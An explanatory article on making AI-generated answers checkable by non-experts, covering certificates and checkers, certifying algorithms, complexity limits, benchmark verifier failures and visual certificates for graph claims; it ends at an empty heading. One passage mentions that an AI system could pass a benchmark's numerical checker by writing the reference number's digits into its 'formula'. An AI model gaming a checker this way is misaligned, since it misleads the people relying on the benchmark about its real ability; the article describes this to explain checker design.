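# Making AI-generated explanations checkable by non-experts: proofs, certificates and the limits of human verification

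## What makes an explanation checkable

Chat-based AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually explain their answers in ordinary language, either unprompted or when asked. People use those explanations to decide whether to believe the answers. Many of these readers are non-experts, who could not have produced the answer and lack the training to judge it unaided. Examples are a patient reading about a drug interaction and a good programmer reading about tax law. Fluency is little help to them, because these systems write just as smoothly when they are wrong. In *GraphTrials*, Förster, Klesen and colleagues (2025) say that one motive for their work on drawings that prove a claim is that chat interfaces can produce explanations that sound plausible but are hard to verify.

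Research on checkable explanations studies what an AI system could supply alongside its prose so that a non-expert, or a program the non-expert has reason to trust, can check an answer without being able to find it. Some of this research is recent and concerns language models directly. Much of the theory comes from older computer science work on ordinary programs, which pose the same problem because users usually can't tell whether a bug has made a result wrong.

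### Truth, support and origin

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether 91 is prime and gets the reply "No, because 7 × 13 = 91." The user might want to know whether the answer is true, whether the explanation supports the answer, and whether the explanation describes how the model reached it. Multiplying 7 by 13 confirms the first two. But the user can't tell from the reply how the model reached the answer, because the reply would look the same whether the model reproduced the factorization from its training text or produced "no" first and the factors afterwards.

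If a model is asked whether 91 is prime and replies "Yes, because 2, 3 and 5 do not divide 91", the answer is false, although every statement in the explanation is true. The explanation omits 7, which does divide 91. It could even be an accurate account of what the model did, if the model tried only those three divisors. The reply "No, because 91 is odd" gives a true answer but an irrelevant reason, since nearly all primes are odd too.

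Prose explanations blur the questions of whether the answer is true, whether the explanation supports it, and whether the explanation accurately describes how the model reached it. A reader who has settled one of these can easily feel that the others are settled too. For most purposes, users need to know whether the answer is true, and they can find out by checking its support. An accurate account of the model's workings matters for other purposes, such as predicting where the model will fail next. Checking the factors of 91 doesn't show whether a model described its own reasoning accurately, which researchers have to find out by experimenting on the model.

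### Certificates and checkers

The pair 7 and 13 is a small example of a certificate, which is extra evidence supplied with an answer that makes the answer much easier to check than to find. For 91, checking the factors is only slightly easier than finding them. For a number with several hundred digits, finding the factors can be infeasible on any computer the user has, while multiplying two proposed factors takes a moment. The checker is the person or program that examines the certificate and accepts or rejects it.

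A checker is sound if it does not accept false claims, or accepts them only with a small, known probability. It is complete if every true claim of the given kind has a certificate it will accept. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a checker can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

"Casting out nines", an old classroom method for checking multiplication, is complete but unsound, because it passes every correct product but also some wrong ones. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) traces it back to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra. The pupil adds up the digits of each number, repeating until one digit remains, then checks that the product of the reduced factors reduces to the same digit as the result. For 12 × 13 = 156, the factors reduce to 3 and 4, their product 12 reduces to 3, and 156 reduces to 12 and then to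 3, so the result passes. But 165 also passes, as does any other result with the right digits in the wrong order.

Randomness can fix this kind of defect. McConnell and colleagues describe a test that Freivalds published in 1977 for the product of two large tables of zeros and ones. The checker multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones, which takes far less computation than multiplying the tables again. A wrong product passes one such trial with probability at most one half, so it passes twenty independent trials less than once in a million. The checker must draw the columns after receiving the answer. If the columns were fixed and public, like the nine in casting out nines, somebody could prepare a wrong answer that passes.

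The remaining trusted parts are those that must be right for an accepted certificate to mean what it seems to mean, such as the input data, the wording of the claim and the checking program. A user who meant 97 but typed 91 will receive a valid certificate for 91 and be misinformed about 97.

### Certifying algorithms

The systematic study of certificates for everyday computing grew out of a bug in LEDA, a popular library of algorithms maintained by Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher. Since 1991, LEDA had included a program to test whether a network is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper with no two lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a network for which the program returned "not planar", together with a drawing of it without crossings. The algorithm was well known to be correct, but the code contained a mistake that took them some days to find. They concluded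 that a yes or no was not enough for this sort of question, and that a program should justify its answers in a way the user can easily check.

A certifying algorithm produces, with each answer, a certificate that can be used to check that answer. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred such algorithms by 2010, and research on them continues. At a Dagstuhl meeting on certifying algorithms, Beyer (2025) presented *Certifying Software Verification*, which applies the idea to programs that verify other programs.

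The definition uses three letters. The user supplies an input x, and the algorithm returns an output y together with a witness w, which is another word for a certificate. A witness predicate W(x, y, w) is a test on the three that comes out true or false. When every input is a legitimate one, W needs these properties:

- Whenever W(x, y, w) is true, y is a correct output for x.
- Working out whether W(x, y, w) is true is trivial.
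- There is a simple proof that a true W(x, y, w) guarantees a correct y.

The guarantee is only that the output is correct if W is true. When W is false, either the output or the witness is bad, and the user cannot tell which. Förster and colleagues restate the guarantee as "if and only if", which cannot be meant literally, because any witness would then have to pass when the output is correct, and evaluating W would be as hard as the original problem. Completeness comes from a separate requirement that, for every input, the algorithm produce an output and a witness that satisfy W.

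The requirement of a simple proof excludes the most obvious candidate for a certificate, a record of everything the program did. A user can replay the record step by step and confirm that the program did those things. But to conclude that the output is correct, the user must also know that the method is right, and proving that is the hard job the certificate was supposed to make unnecessary. A chatbot's long page of working has the same weakness when the reader can follow each line but doesn't know whether the method is right for the problem.

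McConnell and colleagues admit that "trivial" and "simple" are not mathematical terms, and that whether a given algorithm fits them is partly a matter of taste. They had computer scientists in mind. In the planarity case, the certificate for "not planar" is one of two small forbidden patterns inside the network. The proof that these patterns rule out a drawing without crossings takes a paragraph and a formula of Euler's, and an undergraduate can follow it. Readers who can't follow the proof can still run the checker, but unlike computer scientists, they must also trust that the pattern proves the network is not planar.

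A user who can check a certificate does not need to trust whatever produced the answer. An accepted certificate is just as reliable if the algorithm is secret, immensely complicated, or tampered with. It applies only to one output on one input. This suits AI models rather well, because nobody can inspect them the way one inspects a program, and their reliability varies from question to question.

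### A worked example: two teams

Five people, A to E, must split into two teams with no rivals on the same team. The rival pairs are A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E and E–A. Is this possible?

No split into a red team and a green team keeps every pair of rivals apart, and the certificate is the ring A–B–C–D–E–A. If A is on the red team, its rival B must be green, so C must be red, D green and E red. But E and A are rivals, and both are red. Starting with A on green only swaps the colours. To check the certificate, a reader confirms that each of the five links appears in the list of rivalries, that the ring closes, and that it has an odd number of links. The same colouring argument shows that any odd ring makes two teams impossible, and it needs no mathematics beyond counting.

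If E and A are no longer rivals, the answer becomes "yes". The certificate is now the split, {A, C, E} and {B, D}. The checker confirms that the two rivals in each of the four remaining rivalries are in different groups.

For five people, one could also try every split, since there are only sixteen. For thirty people there are more than 500 million splits, but the certificates are still at most about thirty names long. The algorithm that finds them does not try every split. It puts A on red and A's rivals on green, then puts those people's rivals on red, and so on, recording who forced whom. In the ring, A forces B and E onto green, B forces C onto red, and E forces D onto red. This puts C and D, who are rivals, on the same team. Tracing the record back from C and D to A, and adding the rivalry between C and D, gives the five-person ring.

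Whenever two teams are impossible, the list contains an odd ring, so the scheme is complete as well as sound. McConnell and colleagues stress that proving that a certificate always exists is often hard and is a matter for the algorithm's designer. The user only has to see why the certificate they are given proves the answer.

This check relies on the list of rivalries being right, on "rivals must not share a team" being what the organizer wanted, and on the checker consulting the organizer's own list. The last condition is easy to overlook. If a chatbot restates the problem before solving it and accidentally adds a sixth rivalry, a ring checked against the restated list proves nothing about the original. McConnell and colleagues give the example of a sorting program. Its checker must confirm that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the input, and the second check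 requires a copy of the input that the program could not alter.

### Three teams, and certificates for "no"

If we allow three teams, the original five people can be split into {A, C}, {B, D} and {E}. A valid split still certifies a "yes" answer, but certifying a "no" becomes much harder.

Some "no" answers are still easy to certify. Four people who are all rivals of one another cannot form three teams, so the foursome is the certificate. Another case comes from adding to the ring a sixth person, F, who is everyone's rival. F needs a team alone, which leaves two teams for the other five, and the ring cannot be split into two. This list contains no foursome of mutual rivals, so a checker that looked only for foursomes would miss it. The checker could be extended to look for this pattern too, but there would always be more patterns to add. In some large lists, every small group of people can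 split into two teams, yet the whole list cannot split into three, so no small group can serve as the certificate. Nobody knows of a type of short certificate that works for every "no".

In complexity theory, NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a certificate. The two-team problem belongs to both classes. The three-team problem, which textbooks call graph 3-colouring, is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and that every problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently. Deciding whether no three-team split exists is coNP-complete. If every true claim that no such split exists had a short,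 quickly checkable certificate, so would every "no" in every NP problem, and NP and coNP would be the same class.

Most specialists expect that NP and coNP differ, but the question is open. If they do differ, no coNP-complete type of claim has a short certificate for every true instance. A proof that they differ would be a major result, because it would also settle the more famous question of whether P, the class of problems that a program can solve quickly, equals NP. A fast method for solving a problem gives the "no" answers as well as the "yes" answers, so if P equalled NP, NP would equal coNP. The day after OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on open problems in mathematics and computer science, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow remarked in *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought P versus NP closer to being settled.

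A different conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, was however refuted that month. It held that every method of solving 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. Fortnow described the refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The new algorithm beats the exponential bound, but its running time still grows faster than any fixed power of the input size, so even a complete record of its run would not be a short certificate. The hypothesis concerned the time needed to find an answer, so its refutation doesn't change what is known about how short a certificate for "no" can be.

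McConnell and colleagues set no limit on a certificate's length or checking time in their definition of a certifying algorithm. Some colleagues urged them to add one, but it would have confined certifying algorithms to problems that lie in both NP and coNP. Long certificates can be worth having. A step-by-step proof that a list of logical conditions cannot be satisfied may be exponentially long, and each step still be easy to check. They also cite the proof that a travelling-salesman tour through 85,900 cities is the shortest possible. A rule-of-thumb search found the tour but could not guarantee that it was the shortest. Researchers then divided all possible tours into cases and computed a lower bound on the length for each case, and no bound was below the length of the tour they had. Only a computer can go through such a certificate, so users must also trust the checking program.

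This lopsidedness makes some true claims from a chatbot harder to check than others. If a chatbot offers a schedule that it says satisfies everyone, a reader can check the schedule against each person's requirements, but a claim that no such schedule exists may be just as true and come with nothing a reader could check in an afternoon.

### Certificates that rest on assumptions

Given the list, the rivalry ring is a complete proof. Other certificates prove something only if a further condition holds. McConnell and colleagues give the example of looking up an entry in a sorted list. Two neighbouring entries in an alphabetical register show that a name is missing if the name would have to stand between them. Checking this takes a second, but the proof holds only if the whole register is in order. Confirming that means reading all of it, which the lookup was meant to avoid.

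Proving a prediction from data correct requires stronger assumptions. In *Proofs as Explanations*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) study programs that learn from labelled examples to classify new cases, and ask when a few of those examples can prove a prediction correct. Their certificate is a subset of the training data such that every rule in a stated class that makes at most b mistakes on the subset gives the new case the same label. This proves the label correct if the true rule belongs to the stated class and at most b of the training examples are corrupted.

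Suppose a lender judges applicants by income and savings, and the true rule is a straight line on a chart of the two, with approvals on one side and refusals on the other. If a new applicant falls inside the triangle formed by three past applicants who were rightly approved, the new applicant should be approved too, because any straight line that puts the new applicant on the refusal side also puts at least one of the other three there. The three past cases are therefore a complete certificate for the decision. With d measurements instead of two, d + 1 examples suffice whenever the new case lies within the region spanned by the approved ones, by Carathéodory's theorem.

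If one of the past labels might be wrong, a single triangle is not enough. Two triangles that both contain the newcomer and share no corners suffice, because any line that puts the newcomer on the refused side misclassifies at least one corner of each, making two mistakes when at most one label can be wrong. Allowing for more wrong labels requires larger certificates. Blum and colleagues define the robust hollow star number, which gives the exact size of the smallest certificate needed in the worst case for a given class of rules.

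These certificates don't show how the model reached its prediction. They cover every rule in the class, so they would support the same prediction if it had come from a different model or a coin toss. A loan applicant could check the triangle with a ruler, but the triangle gives no reason to think that the true rule is a straight line. If the rule is curved, there can be a pocket of refusals inside the triangle even though all three corners are approved. To rely on the certificate, the applicant has to judge whether the true rule has the assumed simple form, and a non-expert may be no better placed to judge that than to judge the prediction itself. The assumption is at least stated openly, so someone else can dispute it. Some correct predictions have no certificate of this kind, because the training data also allow a rule in the class that would decide otherwise.

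### When the checker is wrong

All of this assumes that the checker works. Under what McConnell and colleagues call the pragmatic approach, the checking program should be so short and simple that any programmer can get it right. LEDA's figures make this plausible. Its program for pairing off as many members of a network as possible has 280 lines, and the checker has 26. For planarity, the program has 900 lines and the checker has 130.

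The research group Epoch AI runs a benchmark called FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved problems in research mathematics chosen so that a program can test a proposed solution. Mathematicians and programmers write a separate checker, or "verifier", for each problem. One problem asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 table of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The table serves as its own certificate, because a computer can check it immediately by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. In August 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution, credited to three people and Claude.

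On 31 July 2026, Epoch AI withdrew two problems from *FrontierMath* because their verifiers could not reliably detect correct solutions, according to the benchmark's changelog. One problem asked for a surface with a high number of singularities (points where it fails to be smooth), and the other asked for an algorithm to recognize a certain kind of knot. The verifiers lacked completeness because they could reject a right answer, so a rejection could not be trusted as evidence that an answer was wrong. A month earlier, Epoch AI had rewritten the instructions for the surface problem because its verifier could not yet handle one of the permitted ways of describing a solution.

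A third problem, about numbers called stretched Littlewood–Richardson coefficients, was removed for a different reason. Solving it required a counterexample to a conjecture, and Epoch AI was no longer confident enough that there is one small enough for the verifier to check. The verifier's code may have been fine, but perhaps there was no counterexample it could accept.

That risk applies to the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates, from very rough guesses about each problem, that the share with no solution of the required form is very likely at least 10 per cent and probably below 40 per cent. The cause is the same asymmetry as with three teams. A program can confirm that a given object has the required properties, but it cannot confirm that no such object exists. Some objects may also exist but be too large to check.

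Some verifiers also sacrifice soundness by design. Epoch AI allows verifiers that provide strong numerical evidence short of proof. One example is a program that factors certain very large numbers within a time limit believed impossible without a general mathematical breakthrough. Repeated success would be impressive but would not prove that the method works in general. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a clearer case from HorizonMath, another benchmark of open problems. Its checker accepts a proposed formula if the formula's value matches a reference number to high precision. An AI system could pass by writing the number's digits into the "formula", so the designers added a language model as a judge to reject such entries. Anyone relying on the checker must now also trust that judge, which is far harder to vouch for than 26 lines of code.

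Epoch AI tests its verifiers on variants of the problems whose solutions mathematicians already know, and has both people and AI models review the code. Despite these sensible precautions, the two faulty verifiers were in the benchmark. Relying on stored answers doesn't prevent errors either. For the older part of FrontierMath, where the answers are known, the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists corrections to 135 problems in June 2026 and the removal of 12 more. Adamczewski and Bloom responded to the problems with hand-written verifiers by requiring solutions in the language of a proof assistant, so that one widely used program checks every solution and nobody has to write a new checker for each problem.

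## Visual certificates: drawings that prove a claim

The certificates described so far are lists of names, numbers or steps. A program can go through such a list quickly, but a person gets tired and loses their place. A good drawing of the same information may let the person see the answer. A visual certificate is a faithful drawing of data, designed to let a viewer see that one stated property holds. Förster, Klesen and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea in a conference paper, as part of a framework they call GraphTrials, and expanded it in a 2025 journal version.

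GraphTrials deals with graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with links, called edges, between some pairs of them. The five people and their rivalries in the two-team problem form a graph, and so do computers joined by cables or companies that send each other money. A graph records only which pairs are linked. Whoever draws it chooses where to put the points, so the same graph can look like a tidy ring or a tangle.

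Most graph-drawing software is designed to produce a readable overall picture that an analyst can explore to notice things. GraphTrials is meant for someone who already has a claim about the graph and must convince a sceptical audience, who may not be experts. Förster and colleagues mention investigators at the Italian Revenue Agency, who study drawings of financial and legal dealings to find suspected tax evaders and then have to show the pattern to the financial police. An Australian regulator has also asked one of the team about drawings that could convince a court that illegal trades took place. The claim to be proved could also come from a chatbot.

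### Prosecution, defence and judge

The framework borrows its roles from a trial. The prosecution lawyer asserts that the graph has some property and produces a drawing to prove it. The defence lawyer looks for reasons to doubt the drawing. Either lawyer can be a person, a program, or a person using a program. The judge is the audience and has to be human. A sceptical viewer can be both judge and defence lawyer. As with any certificate, it doesn't matter how the prosecution lawyer found the evidence.

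Suppose a network administrator discovers that two parts of a company's network can communicate only through one switch. The administrator wants money for new hardware, but the manager who controls the budget knows nothing about network security. In graph terms, the switch is a cut-vertex, a vertex whose removal splits the graph into disconnected pieces.

The administrator first tries a standard circular layout, with all the vertices on one circle and the switch in red. The manager can see an upper group and a lower group with lines running between them, but can't tell whether all the connections go through the red vertex. To be sure, the manager would have to follow the lines from each vertex.

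The second drawing uses a force-directed layout, which treats edges as springs, so vertices with many edges between them end up close together. It shows two clumps that touch only at the red switch. The engineer who designed the network objects that another edge could run between the clumps behind the switch, where nobody would see it. This is a good objection even if there is no such edge, because the drawing would look the same either way.

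For the third drawing, the administrator moves the switch to the bottom of the page, below both clumps. Any edge joining the clumps directly would now cross the empty space between them. The manager can see that none does, and the engineer gives up.

By the usual standards, the third drawing is worse than the second because it is lopsided and its edges cross 26 times, compared with 19 in the second and 81 in the circular layout. But most of the clutter is inside the clumps, where the manager doesn't need to follow anything.

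### What the drawing must satisfy

Förster and colleagues call a drawing a visual certificate if it meets three requirements:

- Unimpeachability: the drawing shows the graph as it really is, and the judge can make out everything needed to validate the claim.
- Checkability: the drawing gives the judge a mental picture from which it is trivial to confirm the claim.
- Simplicity: a simple formal proof leads from that mental picture to the claim. In particular, the judge could tell the drawing apart from any wrong certificate.

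The simplicity requirement provides most of the soundness here. The administrator's second drawing accurately shows a network that has a cut-vertex, but it fails the simplicity requirement because a network without one could produce the same picture. It is arguably not unimpeachable either, since the judge can't see what lies behind the switch. As a counterpart to completeness, Förster and colleagues call a property visually provable if every graph with the property has a visual certificate for it.

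Suppose a prosecutor wants to prove that all the suspects in a money-laundering case belong to one network of payments, which means that the graph is connected. An ordinary force-directed drawing isn't enough, because the defence can reply that the client's group might be a separate network drawn on top of the others. The prosecutor can answer by highlighting a spanning tree, a set of edges that joins all the vertices without forming any loops. If viewers can see that the tree reaches every suspect, they can conclude that the graph is connected.

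The highlighted edges still cross one another eight times, and the defence can say that they form two separate, overlapping trees. To rule that out, the judge would have to trace the tree from vertex to vertex, which is as much work as testing the graph without a certificate. The prosecutor's last drawing puts one suspect in the centre and the rest on rings around that person, according to their distance in the tree, and no two highlighted edges cross. The whole drawing now has 63 crossings, up from 28, but the judge can ignore them.

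### A round tour in a sorted table

A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed tour along a graph's edges that visits every vertex exactly once. Deciding whether a graph has one is NP-complete. Förster and colleagues imagine an AI program that decides this quickly but sometimes reports a cycle where there is none, so a human operator has to reject the false reports.

The program could draw the vertices around a circle in the order of the tour, so that the tour forms the outer ring. The operator has to check that every edge of the ring is there. With a few hundred vertices, a missing edge is a tiny gap in the ring.

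An adjacency matrix works better. This is a table with a row and a column for every vertex, and a mark wherever two vertices share an edge. Here is the ring of rivals A–B–C–D–E–A, with the people listed in the order of the tour:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | ■ | | | ■ |
| B | ■ | | ■ | | |
| C | | ■ | | ■ | |
| D | | | ■ | | ■ |
| E | ■ | | | ■ | |

Each step of the tour except the last joins two neighbours in the list, so the marks for these steps fall right beside the diagonal and form an unbroken band. The last step, from E back to A, fills two opposite corners. If the list ran A, C, B, E, D, the same ten marks would not form this band. Any further rivalries would add marks elsewhere, and the program can colour the tour's marks red to distinguish them. The operator looks for three things, the band and the two corners, even when there are five hundred vertices.

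The operator still has to trust that the table lists every vertex. If the program had left out a sixth person, the band would look just as neat, but it would prove only that a tour of the other five exists.

Sorting a matrix also works for the two-team problem. If the program lists one team first and then the other, a valid split appears as two empty squares on the diagonal, because nobody has a rival on their own team. When no split exists, the certificate is an odd ring, and a viewer would normally have to count its links. Förster and colleagues avoid the counting by sorting the matrix along the ring and making every second row and column thicker. The corner cell that closes the ring is then a square if the ring is odd and an oblong if it is even.

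### What a viewer can take in

These designs rely on research into vision. The visual system first processes the whole field of view at once and picks out simple features such as colour, size and orientation. An item that differs from its surroundings in one of these "pops out", so a viewer finds a red dot among black ones without searching. Patterns and outlines take longer, and recognizing particular objects is slower still, because people do it one object at a time and must use memory.

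People also group things that are close together, similar or joined by a line, following what psychologists call the Gestalt principles. This makes the administrator's circular layout misleading, because viewers at first see a single ring although the network has two parts. Grouping helps in the third drawing, where viewers see two clumps and a switch, the three things the argument is about.

Working memory is the tightest limit. It holds only a few items, so a viewer who checks a circular layout vertex by vertex is likely to lose track of which vertices they have checked. Förster and colleagues expect that such a viewer would never be completely certain, even after checking correctly.

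### Perceptual complexity

Perceptual complexity is the number of separate observations a viewer must make to confirm a claim from a drawing. Förster and colleagues treat the viewer as someone carrying out an algorithm, and use computer scientists' notation for running times. O(1) means the number of observations stays below a fixed limit however large the graph is. O(n) means it grows at most in proportion to n, the number of vertices. The table gives the 2024 paper's main results, where m is the number of edges and k is a number given in the claim.

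| Claim | Difficulty for a computer | Observations by the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| The graph is connected | O(n + m) | O(n) |
| It has a cut-vertex | O(n + m) | O(1) |
| Removing some k − 1 vertices splits it | O(k³n²) | O(k) |
| Every pair of vertices has an edge, or some pair has none | O(n²) | O(1) |
| Two teams are possible, or impossible | O(n + m) | O(1) |
| k teams are possible | NP-complete | O(k) |
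| It has a Hamiltonian cycle | NP-complete | O(1) |
| It has a cycle of length k | NP-complete | O(k) |
| Any coNP-complete claim, such as "there is no Hamiltonian cycle" | coNP-complete | Conjecture: no visual proof |

A Hamiltonian cycle can be easy for a person to see in a drawing, even when it is hard for a computer to find. A computer can quickly test whether a graph is connected, but this is harder to see in a drawing because the viewer has to check that the highlighted tree reaches every vertex.

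The right-hand column depends on what counts as one observation. In the matrix, the whole band counts as one, however long it is, on the assumption that people see an unbroken line at a glance and would notice a break. That may well be true, but it is a claim about eyesight that mathematics can't settle. Förster and colleagues also define perceptual complexity as the time the judge needs. The two definitions agree only if every observation takes about the same time.

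The last row reflects the doubt that coNP-complete claims always have short certificates. A drawing that a viewer can check in a reasonable number of steps would be such a certificate. The journal version adds "in general" because some graphs are easy, such as one with four mutual rivals in the three-team problem.

*frb100-40 After Two Decades* (2026) contains a much larger example, a graph with 4,000 vertices. The task is to choose as many vertices as possible with no edge between any two of them. The certificate is a set of 100 vertices that meets this condition. No larger set is possible because the vertices fall into 100 groups of 40, and an edge connects every two vertices in the same group, so a valid set has at most one vertex from each group.

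### When the graph outgrows the screen

That graph has 572,774 edges, and a program checked all of them to confirm that no edge joins two of the 100 chosen vertices. To check this by eye, a viewer would need a drawing of the graph's adjacency matrix, which has 4,000 rows. A common laptop screen has 1,080 rows of pixels, so each pixel would have to represent about 14 cells. If the 100 chosen vertices came first, the viewer would have to check that a square 27 pixels wide was empty. A single edge between two of them would slightly darken two of those pixels.

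Förster and colleagues accept that a screen may be too small to show a large graph faithfully. The usual remedy is to let viewers zoom, but then they decide where to look and have to remember the other parts. Förster and colleagues worry that viewers would then judge more by their expectations and less by what is plainly visible.

Drawing only the evidence for a claim saves space, but it is safe only for some claims. A spanning tree proves that a graph is connected as long as every edge in the tree is real, because the omitted edges cannot disconnect it. A drawing that omits edges cannot prove that a vertex is a cut-vertex, because the viewer has to see every edge to know that none bypasses the vertex.

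### Who checks the drawing against the data?

In GraphTrials this is the job of the defence lawyer, which in the simplest case is a program that compares the graph in the drawing with the original data and rejects the drawing if they differ. The same program could check every drawing in a given style. But the journal version by Förster and colleagues still listed such a program as something that would be helpful to have.

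A non-expert needs a check that the drawing matches the data. The manager sees a drawing of the network but has never seen the list of cables. If a bug leaves out the one cable that bypasses the switch, the third drawing still looks correct, and the company buys hardware it doesn't need. For a spanning tree or a round tour, the danger is an edge that appears in the drawing but not in the data.

Research on how people compare graphs suggests that viewers may struggle to notice a mistake in a drawing by comparing it with one they already know. Jung, Rhee and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Graphs Like Humans*, collected 2,208 judgements from 32 people about which of two graphs was more like a third. The participants relied more on overall shape and the density of edges than on the exact connections. Wallner et al. found that people notice differences between drawings more easily when the outline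 changes, when the area is sparse or when new crossings appear. An edge missing from the middle of a dense cluster meets none of these conditions, so it is probably hard to notice. Neither experiment asked people to check a proof, where a single edge can determine whether the proof is correct.

### Why not just ask a program?

If the judge has to trust a program to compare the drawing with the data, that program could also check the evidence. Confirming that a spanning tree reaches every vertex takes only a few more lines of code. Förster and colleagues concede that this would be faster and need fewer pieces of software, but they give two reasons for preferring a drawing.

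One argument for visual certificates is that in some places, such as a court, it may be better to show people a drawing with a short explanation than to tell them that software has analysed the network and found the evidence. This has some merit, because lawyers can point at a line in a drawing and argue about it, and a judge who has followed the argument can give reasons for a verdict. But this is mainly an argument about what persuades people, and a drawing that misrepresents the network would persuade them just as well.

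The other reason is that people can spot some bugs in a drawing. They can see when the evidence doesn't support the claim. If the highlighted tree misses a vertex, for example, a dot will have no coloured line leading to it. But a viewer who doesn't have the data can't tell when the drawing shows the wrong graph. So with a drawing, the judge no longer has to trust the part of a checker that examines the evidence, but must still trust whatever compared the drawing with the data, and now the drawing software too.

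Perhaps a better reason to use a drawing is that it shows what the claim means. A manager learns very little from reading "cut-vertex found: switch 14", but a drawing of two clumps joined only at that switch lets them see what would be cut off if it failed. They might also recognize one of the clumps as a disused storeroom.

A visual certificate works only if the viewer knows how to read the drawing. Förster and colleagues acknowledge that their examples assume familiarity with terms like "cut-vertex", and that fewer people are used to matrices than to dots and lines. They suggest adding explanations, as lawyers do in court. Diagrams in specialist tools can also be hard to read. *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (2026) asked 12 people about the diagrams in Tamarin, a program that verifies security protocols. Five rated them intuitive or very intuitive, and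 four moderately so. The study notes that a diagram that takes experience to read is least useful to the people who most need guidance.

### Diagrams that hide faults

Software designers who use formal specifications, which describe a system in a precise logical language, know from experience that drawings can mislead. Tools such as Alloy and Forge generate examples that fit the specification, and the designer looks at diagrams of them to check that the specification describes the intended system. If an example looks wrong, the specification contains a mistake. The diagram therefore has to show faults that nobody has thought of yet.

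The tools' standard diagrams are plain graphs of dots and arrows. They leave nothing out but soon become unreadable. *Grounded Language Design for Lightweight Diagramming for Formal Methods* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2024) reports that one student called them useless beyond about ten items. Many students therefore write programs that draw a picture suited to the subject, such as a game board or a hand of cards.

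Prasad and colleagues show how such pictures can go wrong, using two examples made by experts. The first illustrates the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle about people who sit around a table and share forks. When the specification mistakenly allowed six forks for five philosophers, the picture still showed five forks. The second was designed for search trees, in which each item has at most two separate branches below it. When two branches in an example led to the same item, the picture hid the fault. An author can add checks for known mistakes, but the pictures are meant to help people find mistakes that nobody anticipated.

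Their own tool, Cope and Drag, starts from the standard diagram and lets the user add a few rules, for instance that left branches go below and to the left, or that items related in a certain way go in a circle. The diagram must obey every rule, and if that is impossible, the tool shows an error message instead. It drew no diagram for the faulty search tree, and it drew the philosophers in a circle with all six forks. Penrose, an older system for mathematical diagrams, always produces a picture, even when the user has declared two sets to be both overlapping and separate.

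Prasad and colleagues ran three online experiments on people with some background in computer science. They paid each participant five dollars for about 15 minutes.

In the first experiment, 38 people answered questions about a card game, a subway map or baskets of fruit. Each person saw one subject in the standard diagram and another in a Cope and Drag diagram. They answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly with Cope and Drag and 48 per cent with the standard diagram, and took about as long with either. The subway map, where positions matter most, showed the biggest gain, from 31 to 56 per cent. In a second experiment, with 30 people, pictures of fruit replaced the labels in the fruit diagram. The score rose from 73 to 87 per cent, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance.

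The third experiment comes closest to checking a claim. Forty people judged whether a diagram showed a valid noughts-and-crosses board or a valid human face. They saw a valid example first and then a faulty one, such as a face with an eyebrow level with the eyes. Of the 35 who gave a definite verdict on the faulty example in Cope and Drag, 25 recognized the fault and explained it correctly. With the standard diagram, 16 of 37 did.

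That is a clear improvement, but 10 of the 35 still missed or misdescribed a fault in something as familiar as a face or a noughts-and-crosses board. Unlike a visual certificate, these diagrams did not highlight any evidence, so the task was harder than the judge's in GraphTrials. However, the participants knew some computer science, which most judges would not.

### Witness drawings for treewidth

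Other researchers have begun to design visual certificates for more difficult properties. Chiu, Depian and colleagues (2025) chose treewidth, which measures how close a graph is to being a tree. Many problems that are hard for graphs in general become easy when the treewidth is small.

You can show that a graph has small treewidth by arranging small, overlapping groups of its vertices, called bags, in a tree. Every vertex must be in some bag, both ends of every edge must be together in some bag, and the bags containing any given vertex must be connected within the tree. The width is the size of the largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width possible. For the ring of five rivals, the bags {A, B, C}, {A, C, D} and {A, D, E}, arranged in a row, meet these conditions. Each of the five rivalries fits inside a bag, and anyone who is in more than one bag is in consecutive bags.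 The width is two, so the treewidth is at most two, though the bags don't prove that no narrower arrangement exists.

In a witness drawing, each bag is a disc with its vertices and edges inside, and a coloured line called a track joins the copies of the same vertex in neighbouring discs. A viewer can follow vertex A's track to check that it is unbroken. Chiu and colleagues argue that such drawings meet all three GraphTrials requirements, though they admit that checking one takes a while. Producing a drawing with the fewest possible crossings is also slow. An early version of the program took more than eight minutes for a graph with four bags and a width of three, so the researchers developed faster methods that usually come close to the minimum.

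They then asked 12 people with a background in the field, ten of them doctoral students, to evaluate five styles of drawing. The participants rated how easy each step of the check would be, but nobody measured whether they could do it. They rated a style based on matrices worst for nearly every step, possibly because they were less used to matrices, although they ranked it second for looks. The style they found least attractive got good ratings for ease of checking. If even specialists find matrices hard to use, the single glance that GraphTrials allows for a sorted matrix may not be enough for a manager or a juror. A red band is still much simpler to check than a tree of bags, though.

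One participant noticed a missing track in an early version of one drawing. Chiu and colleagues take this as a sign of how well the participant understood the drawing. But the specialists who made this faulty certificate had missed the error, and Chiu and colleagues mention nobody else who noticed it. They say the next step is a larger study that measures performance.

### Has anyone tested GraphTrials on people?

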